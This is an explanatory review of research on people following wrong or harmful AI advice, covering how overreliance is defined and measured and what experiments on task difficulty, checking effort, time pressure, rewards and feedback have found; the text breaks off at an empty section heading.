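# When People Follow Harmful AI Advice, and Whether Screening Users or Restricting Access Would Help

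## What overreliance on harmful AI advice is and how it is measured

People ask AI systems for advice about symptoms, contracts, computer code, money and relationships. Some of that advice is wrong, and some people follow it even when they would have decided better alone. Researchers call this overreliance. They studied it in aircraft cockpits long before chatbots existed, and the spread of chatbots has made it a concern for the general public. Designers can respond by changing the advice or the interface. Companies and governments can also screen users, which means assessing them to decide what access each person gets, or restrict who may use AI for what. All of these remedies require a way to tell over-reliant users from sensible ones.

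### Harmful advice and its sources

Advice is harmful if following it leaves the user or someone else worse off than the decision the user would otherwise have made. If an AI misreads an X-ray that the doctor would have misread too, the advice is wrong but not harmful, because the patient is no worse off. Accurate advice can also be harmful, as when a chatbot gives someone with an eating disorder correct instructions for severe fasting.

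Much harmful advice comes from systems that are built to help but get something wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six case citations invented by a language model. Unsafe content is advice that is dangerous to act on, whether or not each statement in it is true. Ibrahim and colleagues mention unsafe treatment plans and code with security holes.

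Harm can also come from an adviser that serves someone other than the person it advises. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of financial advisers who push whichever product earns them the largest bonus. Someone who designs an AI for that purpose wants customers to accept its advice and gains nothing by helping them tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues think such conflicts are becoming less typical, because people who seek advice can now often shape the adviser around their own goals. That is truer of a hospital commissioning a diagnostic tool than of a member of the public using a company's chatbot.

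### Overreliance, trust and automation bias

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong or harmful. Researchers usually measure it as the share of such advice that a user follows. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, and appropriate reliance is following right advice while rejecting wrong advice.

All three terms describe what people do. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach one's goals, and it doesn't always match behavior. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied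 Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = .425). Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the AI, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what users do.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues and quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow its recommendation. Experiments on AI advice mostly count commission errors. Automation bias is one possible cause of those errors. Another is cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term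 for adopting an AI's answer with little or no reasoning of one's own. Alberdi (2009) objected that the word "over-reliance" suggests a mistaken diagnosis and leads organisations to introduce training or new procedures that don't address some of the causes. It is safest to use the word only to describe how often people follow harmful advice, without implying why they do.

Overreliance is hard to separate from sensible delegation. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, includes an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time consults an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 decisions, the person would make about 40,000 mistakes alone and about one by always following the AI. An experimenter who grades by outcomes would still record an overreliance rate of 100%, because the person followed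 the AI the one time it was wrong. Fok and Weld instead propose grading the strategy by asking whether the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better.

If an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, Schemmer and colleagues note, the best policy is to always follow the AI when it is better on average than the user and never when it is worse. Judging case by case helps only if the user can spot some of the errors and the expected loss from a mistake outweighs the time and effort of checking the advice. A high rate of following wrong advice therefore shows poor judgement only where the user could have caught the errors with reasonable effort.

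### The standard experiment

Most researchers now use a design in which the user answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Schemmer and colleagues ran it with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews came from a collection in which paid writers had written the fakes, so the experimenters knew the right answers.

Each participant practised on two reviews with feedback and then judged 16 without it. For each review, the participant read the plain text, chose "genuine" or "fake", and rated their confidence. The screen then showed the AI's verdict, and for half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had influenced that verdict. The participant could keep or change the answer and then rated their confidence again. Participants received a base payment of €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

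The AI was a text classifier with an accuracy of 86%, but the experimenters selected 16 of its verdicts so that eight were wrong. A planted error is wrong advice that experimenters insert on purpose to count who follows it. Here the classifier made the errors itself. Other teams simulate the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, seven of which did this.

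The first answer shows what the user would have decided without help, the baseline that the definition of harm requires. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or already held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses this problem.

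In a variant, the advice-first design, the advice appears with the task and the user answers once. Raees and Papangelis found the two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies and the advice-first design in four; some studies used both. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the advice-first design because in many real decisions people don't first answer on their own, and because people may cling to a first guess once they have stated it. Making users commit to an answer before they see the advice is also a mild form of cognitive forcing, a term for interface designs that make users think first. The two-step design probably understates how far people follow a chatbot that they consult before forming their own view. However, the advice-first design leaves no record of what each user would have decided alone.

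### The measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Follow rate on wrong advice (overreliance) | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice given |
| Relative AI reliance | initially wrong users who switch to right advice ÷ all cases of an initially wrong user and right advice |
| Relative self-reliance | initially right users who resist wrong advice ÷ all cases of an initially right user and wrong advice |
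| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) |

The follow rate is the simplest of these measures and doesn't require participants to answer before seeing the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice given without an explanation and 37.7% given with one, so they followed roughly 60% of it. That figure includes cases where people would have made the same mistake without the advice.

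Relative self-reliance leaves those people out. It covers only the cases in which advice could turn a right decision into a wrong one, so it comes closest to measuring harm. Among Schemmer and colleagues' participants who saw no explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. They rejected most of the wrong advice, but also most of the right advice that would have corrected them. The 28% who followed wrong advice cannot be compared with the 60% in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, because the two figures have different denominators and come from different tasks. Researchers have not settled on one convention. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten measure reliance using only the advice and the final answer, and ten also use the user's first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues do.

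Researchers report both relative measures because one change to an interface can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed more good advice when explanations included examples than when they only listed features, which raised relative AI reliance. With examples, people also followed more bad advice than they did with no explanation, which lowered relative self-reliance by between 1 and 25%.

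Weight of advice measures how far people move a numerical estimate toward the advice they receive. Suppose someone guesses that a repair will cost 1,000 euros, sees an AI estimate of 1,400 and settles on 1,300. They moved 300 euros of the 400 that separated their guess from the advice, so the weight is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined if the first guess and the advice are the same. It also does not reflect whether the advice was good, so a study of overreliance has to calculate it separately for good and bad estimates.

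### Why the total share of advice followed misleads

Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 80 of them. Two users each follow 84 of its recommendations.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 13 of 80 (16%) |
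| Final decisions that are right | 80 | 70 |

A log that recorded only how often people accept advice would show no difference between A and B. Yet B's overreliance is 85% and A's is 60%, and B also rejects more of the good advice. B chooses which advice to follow no better than chance, since someone who followed 84% of it at random would also make about 70 right decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general relation between how often people follow advice and how many decisions they get right. For this AI, following 84% of the advice could lead to anywhere from 64 to 96 right decisions. The researchers also use "over-reliance" in an aggregate sense, to mean following a larger share of advice than the AI gets right. By that standard A and B over-rely equally, since both follow 84% of the advice and the AI is 80% accurate.

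The overreliance rate can also mislead on its own. A third user who accepted all the AI's advice would have a rate of 100% and still get 80 decisions right, ten more than B. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. It measures both against the payoff a rational decision-maker could expect from the same task. B's loss is almost entirely of the second kind, and a warning to use the AI less would do little to reduce it.

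### Where the research began, and what planted errors can show

Research on AI advice grew out of two older lines of work. Psychologists studying advice between people set up a "judge", who decides, and an "adviser", who recommends, and the answer-advice-answer design comes from their work. Engineers and psychologists in aviation studied automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early planted-error study in which 80 students flew a simple simulator, half of them with a monitoring aid that was right 94% of the time. The aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and on average the students obeyed 3.92 of them. They had been warned that the aid could err and the instruments could not, and they underestimated its accuracy at about 82%, so excessive trust is a poor explanation for what they did. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid scored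 higher than those without it, 88.67 against 83.68, although Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated such results as cause for alarm about cockpit design. In medicine, *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease care, cites a study with similar findings, in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

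Experiments with planted errors are well suited to showing whether something like a deadline makes overreliance worse, because experimenters know which advice is wrong and can assign people to conditions at random. They are much weaker evidence of how often people over-rely in daily life. A mistake about a hotel review costs 12 cents, and people with so little to lose may check less than they would before choosing a treatment. The error rates are also unusual, and this may make overreliance look lower than it is. Half of the advice in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on highly capable systems and under-relied on weaker ones, so overreliance on an assistant that seldom errs could be higher than these experiments suggest. Most of the studies also last a single session, which is too short to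 show whether people learn from being misled, and 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes findings from simulated reading experiments as "signals", useful for suggesting hypotheses.

Chatbots create further problems for this design. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation has no single moment of decision, that an answer may be partly right, and that a user may accept an argument but reject the recommendation it supports. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer against which to count errors. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking whether users check what they are told, and following up with them days or weeks later to see how their decisions turned out.

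## Experiments on task difficulty and the effort of checking

Checking an AI's advice for mistakes takes time and effort. One explanation of overreliance is that people follow bad advice because finding out that it is bad seems more trouble than it is worth. If this is right, overreliance should rise as advice gets harder to check and fall as the consequences of mistakes get worse.

### When checking is worth the effort

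On average, a user gains by checking a piece of advice when

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the error, L is the loss from following wrong advice and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check reveals 60% of its errors, following a wrong answer costs 100 euros, and the check takes 2 euros' worth of time. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 euros, which is more than the 2 euros of time, so the user should check. On a harder task, a check might reveal only 30% of the errors and take 4 euros' worth of time. The expected gain is then only 1.5 euros, so the user does better to accept the advice unchecked.

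A modest change in the effort of checking can therefore produce a large change in overreliance. On the easier task, the user follows only the 40% of wrong advice that the check misses. On the harder task, the user does not check and follows all of it, although the AI is just as accurate and the consequences of a mistake are no worse. Checking would be worthwhile on the harder task only if the AI were wrong more than 13% of the time.

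This simplified illustration assumes that a user who finds an error can then make the right decision, and that checking never leads anyone to reject good advice. It also assumes that users know all four quantities, when in practice they have to guess. L covers only losses that the user cares about, so someone whose mistakes harm other people instead has less reason to check.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formally models a similar choice, between accepting an AI's answer and working out one's own. People accept the AI's answer if its chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus a discount. The discount is the cost of the effort divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. Suppose a worker would be right 85% of the time alone, would pay 2 euros to avoid the effort, and gains 20 euros more from a right decision than from a wrong one. The discount is 2 ÷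 20, or 10 percentage points, so the worker accepts advice from any AI that is right more than 75% of the time. This is sensible for the worker, but an employer or client who cares only about accuracy is worse off if the AI is right less than 85% of the time.

### The maze experiments

Earlier experiments had mostly found that explaining an AI's advice did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers concluded that deferring to machines was part of human psychology. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested instead that the explanations in those experiments had not made checking the advice easier, because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

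They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that named one exit. Easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Participants given easy or medium mazes solved 30, and the AI was wrong on six of these. Participants given hard mazes solved only 15, because each took longer. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

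Without the highlighted route, people followed more wrong advice on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones, which people could solve at a glance. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find a clear one. They also did not find that the benefit of highlighting on hard mazes depended on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

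A second experiment changed the explanation but not the mazes. Some participants got the route as a written list of turns ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace themselves. They followed more wrong advice than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as much as people who got no explanation. In a third experiment, on hard mazes, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed any wrong advice. The group was small, but the result suggests that people readily reject a machine's advice when its mistake is obvious.

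When 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer, they followed wrong advice less often with the larger bonus.

The last experiment measured the effort of checking by how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation as well for less. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. The cost-benefit account needs independent measurements like these, because without them its supporters can explain any result afterwards by saying that checking took too much effort or too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues do something close to this when they suggest that the medium mazes may not have been hard enough for highlighting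 to help.

The mazes also made checking unusually reliable. A highlighted route showed exactly how the AI had reached its answer, and every error appeared as a broken wall. A language model can give a fluent, plausible justification for a wrong answer, with no sign of the error as easy to spot as a broken wall.

### What makes a task harder

People are less likely to solve a large maze alone than a small one, which may lower their confidence, and the AI's answer takes longer to check. Outside the laboratory, the AI often also makes more mistakes on harder tasks. Low confidence in their own answer gives people a reason to rely on the AI, and the extra time needed to check its advice is a reason to accept it unverified, but more frequent AI errors are a reason to check more.

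*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) changed several of these factors at once. Its 392 participants searched a map of 2,000 social-media posts for signs of an epidemic in a fictional city. About 36% of the posts mentioned illness in the easy version, and about 9% did in the hard version. For most participants, an AI learned from the posts they had flagged and suggested ten more at a time. These participants acted on its suggestions 57% of the time in the hard version and 50% in the easy one, although they rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy in the hard version. Of the suggestions they accepted, 2.97% were irrelevant in the hard version and 1.45% in the easy one.

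That doubling is weak evidence that difficulty makes people less careful, because the AI was also less accurate in the hard version. If it suggested twice as many irrelevant posts and people accepted the same fraction of them, the share of irrelevant posts among accepted suggestions would roughly double even if people were just as careful. The figures are also not overreliance rates, which would measure the share of wrong advice that people accepted. They are low partly because participants could easily check any post by moving the cursor over it to read it.

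In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied only how people could check an AI's answers. They asked 162 people to judge the correctness of answers that the AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were planted errors. One group could check against the full article, another against the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third against a language model's explanation of the answer. The model was instructed to justify the answer, but when the answer was wrong, its explanations sometimes pointed out the error instead.

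| Material for checking | Time per judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Language model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the material, so skipping the check doesn't explain the third group's poor result. The explanations cut both the time and the chance of catching an error by almost half compared with the full article, so both c and d in the formula fell. The passages saved more than a quarter of the time without making people worse at catching errors. Making checking easier therefore reduces overreliance only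 if the easier check still exposes mistakes.

The results also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people who saw the model's explanations were less accurate than people who had the full article, and they accepted far more answers. This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the idea that the effort of checking matters, since verifying a summary means reading more of the article.

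*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) mainly varied the AI's error rate. The researchers showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a prize of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the simplest or the most complex diagrams had failed made no significant difference.

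These bids measure willingness to use an AI, not willingness to follow its wrong advice, but they are relevant to how people estimate e. Based on the failures alone, the chance to use the tool was worth about 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. The bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20, so people seem to have adjusted in the right direction but too little. Caution about their own ability to instruct the tool could explain part of the gap.

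The experiments differ in what they varied:

| Comparison | Difficulty of the task without AI | Cost of checking | AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, maze size | varied | varied | fixed at 20% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighted or written route | fixed | varied | fixed at 20% |
| Ha and colleagues, share of relevant posts | varied | about the same per suggestion | varied |
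| Irons and colleagues, material for checking | fixed | varied | fixed at about 30% |
| Anthis and colleagues, number of failures | fixed | fixed | varied |

The evidence that the effort and quality of checking affect overreliance is fairly good, because two experiments varied them while keeping the task and the AI's accuracy the same. The separate effect of low confidence is less clear, because none of these experiments varied how confident people felt while keeping everything else the same.

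### Questions on which the AI is unsure

Human judgment should be most useful where the AI is least reliable. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. The questions ranged from logic puzzles and graduate-level science to detecting deceptive behavior by an AI. Forty-six people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. They could also search the internet.

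On the 122 questions used for the main results, people without help were right 28.4% of the time, people who saw the AI's answers 38.3%, and the AI alone 37.7%. People's accuracy improved clearly on questions that the AI got right, from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions that it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People adopted an AI suggestion 77.0% of the time when the AI was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

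Most of the decisions counted in the 61.0% did no harm in the sense used here. People without help were wrong on about four in five of the same questions, so the AI's mistakes mostly replaced mistakes that people would have made anyway. Some of the adopted suggestions were correct, presumably because the AI's second answer was sometimes right when its first was not. Harm was clearer on 15 of the full set of 191 questions, where both suggestions were wrong, most unaided people answered correctly, and most people who saw the suggestions did not.

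Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by the effort of checking. Suggestions helped with questions about long stories, because a reader with a possible answer in mind knew what to look for. They hurt performance on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, which a careful person could solve but could also avoid working through by accepting the suggestion. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by reading through the questions afterwards and did not vary how much effort checking took.

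The AI was wrong on 62% of these questions. At that error rate, checking would be well worth the effort even in the harder example above, where the expected gain would be 18.6 euros and the cost 4. The participants had less at stake because they earned an hourly rate. They may also have overestimated the AI, or doubted that they could find its mistakes. Such doubts were more common for difficult problems in a small multinational pilot, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), where the share of participants who thought they could verify an AI's output fell to 68.2%.

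Marking where an AI is unsure, so that users know what to check, can instead increase their reliance on it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more when uncertainty was marked on individual words. When it was marked on the relations stated in an answer, they consulted outside sources less, perhaps because they took the markings to mean that someone had already checked the answer.

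### Following advice against the evidence

The effort of checking cannot explain every case. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even when it contradicted the available evidence and their own assessment, which cost both them and third parties money.

The experiment used a trust game that the same team had described a year earlier in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023). In each round, a player either keeps a sum of money or hands it all to a partner, and the experimenters triple the amount handed over. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over 10 euros ends up with either 15 or nothing, so handing it over gains money on average only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to share. In one round, the player gets a recommendation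 based on the partner's past decisions, labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert. A control group sees the same history but gets no advice, which shows what people tend to do on their own.

Players in this game had little to look up, so checking took almost no effort. The cost-benefit account fits their behavior only if they thought the AI was very unlikely to be wrong. They received advice only once, so they had no track record to base that belief on.

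This seems to conflict with the maze experiment, in which nobody followed advice that was visibly wrong. The results probably differ because a route through a wall is certainly a mistake, while a partner who has been selfish before may still share this time. A player can suppose that the AI has noticed something they missed. Many real decisions, such as whether to hire someone or lend them money, are more like the trust game than the maze. Making the evidence easier to inspect would do little for people who have already seen it and disregarded it.

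## Experiments on time pressure, rewards and feedback

If people accept bad advice because checking it takes effort, a deadline should make them accept more of it, and a reward for accuracy should make them accept less. In the formula e × d × L > c, a deadline raises c because checking takes time away from the rest of the task, and a reward raises L. Each prediction has failed in some experiments.

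### Logic puzzles against a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and finding the best medicine took several steps. In 60% of cases, a simulated AI recommended the best medicine. In 20% it recommended a second-best one that also worked, and in the other 20% it recommended a wrong one. The researchers counted an answer as overreliance if it matched an AI recommendation that was second-best or wrong.

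One group saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, and a second saw it only after giving their own answer. A third group got an unpredictable mix of these two formats and puzzles without AI, and a fourth never had AI. Each puzzle had a 60-second timer that turned red when time ran out, but participants could keep working.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the timer. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked against the timer kept up their pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with the timer throughout or without it.

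| | Overreliance, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Accuracy score, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |
| Mix | 50% → 44% | 76 → 54 | 73% → 73% |
| No AI | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant (p = 0.008). The rise was smaller among people who answered first, and overreliance did not rise in the mixed group.

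The extra overreliance did little damage to accuracy, which fell by only three points in the advice-first group, partly because a second-best medicine earned half marks. At 41 seconds per puzzle, a person finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 16 at the slower pace. People without AI lost 15 points of accuracy when they hurried. Relying on this AI was sensible on average for someone who had to work fast, although it meant adopting more of its mistakes.

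### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each tissue image were tumor cells, a figure that laboratories need before they can rely on some genetic tests. Each participant judged 20 images alone and the same images again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

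The researchers used a variant of the weight of advice to measure how far people moved toward the AI's advice. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

That increase does not by itself show more overreliance. Without AI, the participants' average error grew from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they had to hurry, so they had good reason to give their own judgment less weight. With AI, the error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Some of the apparent movement toward the AI may also be ordinary inconsistency, because the first estimates were two weeks old and people who judge the same image twice rarely give the same number. A countdown could increase that inconsistency.

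Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, the minimum for one common genetic test, but the final estimate was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. This happened in 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7%, and half of those were made under time pressure. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with time pressure and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made such errors worse but not more frequent, though each average is based on 19 judgments.

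### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report the largest of these experiments on deadlines, with 1,372 people in all. They contrast cognitive surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the result.

Their participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants with access to AI could open a chat window with ChatGPT beside each question and ask whatever they liked. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong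 one, with a short explanation in both cases.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory, with 121 people without AI access and 238 with it. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People without access answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access answered 71.0% correctly where the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong.

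The 79.8% overstates the harm, because people without AI got more than half of the answers wrong anyway, presumably often by making the same tempting mistake. Access to a faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, although participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of those questions. If having the chat available made no difference unless they opened it, a rough estimate of the loss on the questions where they did is 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So of every 100 consultations with the faulty assistant, about 80 ended with its answer, and about 27 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Study 2 supports the assumption that an unopened chat made no difference, since people who used the chat at most once did about as well as people without it.

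Access to AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall reliably among those who happened to get more faulty answers. Wharton Executive Education (2026), which is part of Shaw and Nave's business school, suggests in its summary of the research that AI suppresses the sense that something is wrong, but the experiments did not measure this directly.

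Shaw and Nave also did not measure surrender directly. They classified every adopted wrong answer as surrender and every correct rejection as offloading. People would therefore count as having surrendered even if they had thought hard about the assistant's explanation and found it convincing, or had already made the same mistake and consulted the AI for confirmation. The results show that people adopted wrong answers very often, but not how much they thought before doing so.

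People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those with a high need for cognition were less likely to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people with a high need for cognition were also harder to persuade.

### The 30-second limit

In Study 2, all 485 participants had access to the chat, and about half had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit did not make people follow more wrong advice, as those with the limit followed 72.3% of it and those without followed 74.6%. Those with the limit also followed less of the right advice, 67.4% compared with 80.3%, though this drop may be larger than the drop for wrong advice only by chance. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the drop for right advice.

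Time pressure clearly lowered accuracy. On one question that each person had to answer without AI, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with 30 seconds. In data pooled from all three studies, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and when the AI was right, and by 11.3 points when the AI was wrong. Wrong AI advice therefore did no more damage under time pressure than without it.

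Press reports have put the effect of time pressure in this research at 12 points, but Shaw and Nave report that figure as the fall in correct rejections. Of the questions on which people consulted a faulty assistant, the share where they rejected its answer and gave the right one fell by about 12 points under time pressure, to 6.2%. The share where they rejected its answer but were still wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. They adopted the wrong answer on the other 80%, about 4 points more than without the time limit. The 80% doesn't match the 72.3% in Study 2, so the two analyses must count some cases differently, perhaps those in which time ran out.

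Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to offloading. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), and these odds can rise because fewer people reach the right answer, even if no more people follow the AI.

### Why deadlines have different effects

Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer explains much of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues point to research on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one considers and adjust away from it. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner, so they stay closer to the AI's answer if they see it first and closer to their own if they have just worked it out.

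This fits the results from the alien puzzles, where the timer raised overreliance most among people who saw the advice first. It also fits the results from the pathologists, who had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and probably remembered few of them when they saw the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a study by Cao and colleagues as support. Everyone in that study answered before seeing the advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less.

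In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people had to open the chat and ask a question before they saw any advice, which took several of the 30 seconds. Those who did so were probably already inclined to use the answer, and people followed three-quarters of the wrong advice even without a time limit, which left less room for an increase. The type of question may also matter, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to give when they think too little. A hurried person who ignored the assistant therefore often made the same mistake.

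None of these experiments separately varied the order of advice, the effort needed to get it and the type of question, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, deadlines are most dangerous where software shows a recommendation before the user has looked at the case.

### A reward with feedback

For Study 3, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. About half earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The others got neither the reward nor the feedback. On questions where people consulted a faulty assistant, the reward and feedback together raised the rate at which they overrode its advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People given the reward and feedback also followed slightly more of the correct advice, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

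| Accuracy | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The reward and feedback did not appear to reduce the harm from bad advice, even though people who received them rejected it twice as often. Without the reward and feedback, people's accuracy was about 12 points lower with a faulty assistant than alone (30.7 versus 42.4). With them, it was about 19 points lower (45.5 versus 64.2), because unaided accuracy improved more than accuracy with the faulty assistant. Each person answered only one question without AI, so the growth of the gap could be due to chance.

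The same people got both the reward and the feedback, so we cannot tell from this experiment which one worked. The reward gave people more to lose from a mistake. People learned from the feedback, among other things, that an assistant they had trusted was wrong about half the time, which should raise their estimate of e. The feedback may also have made them realize that the questions were tricky.

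### Rewards without feedback

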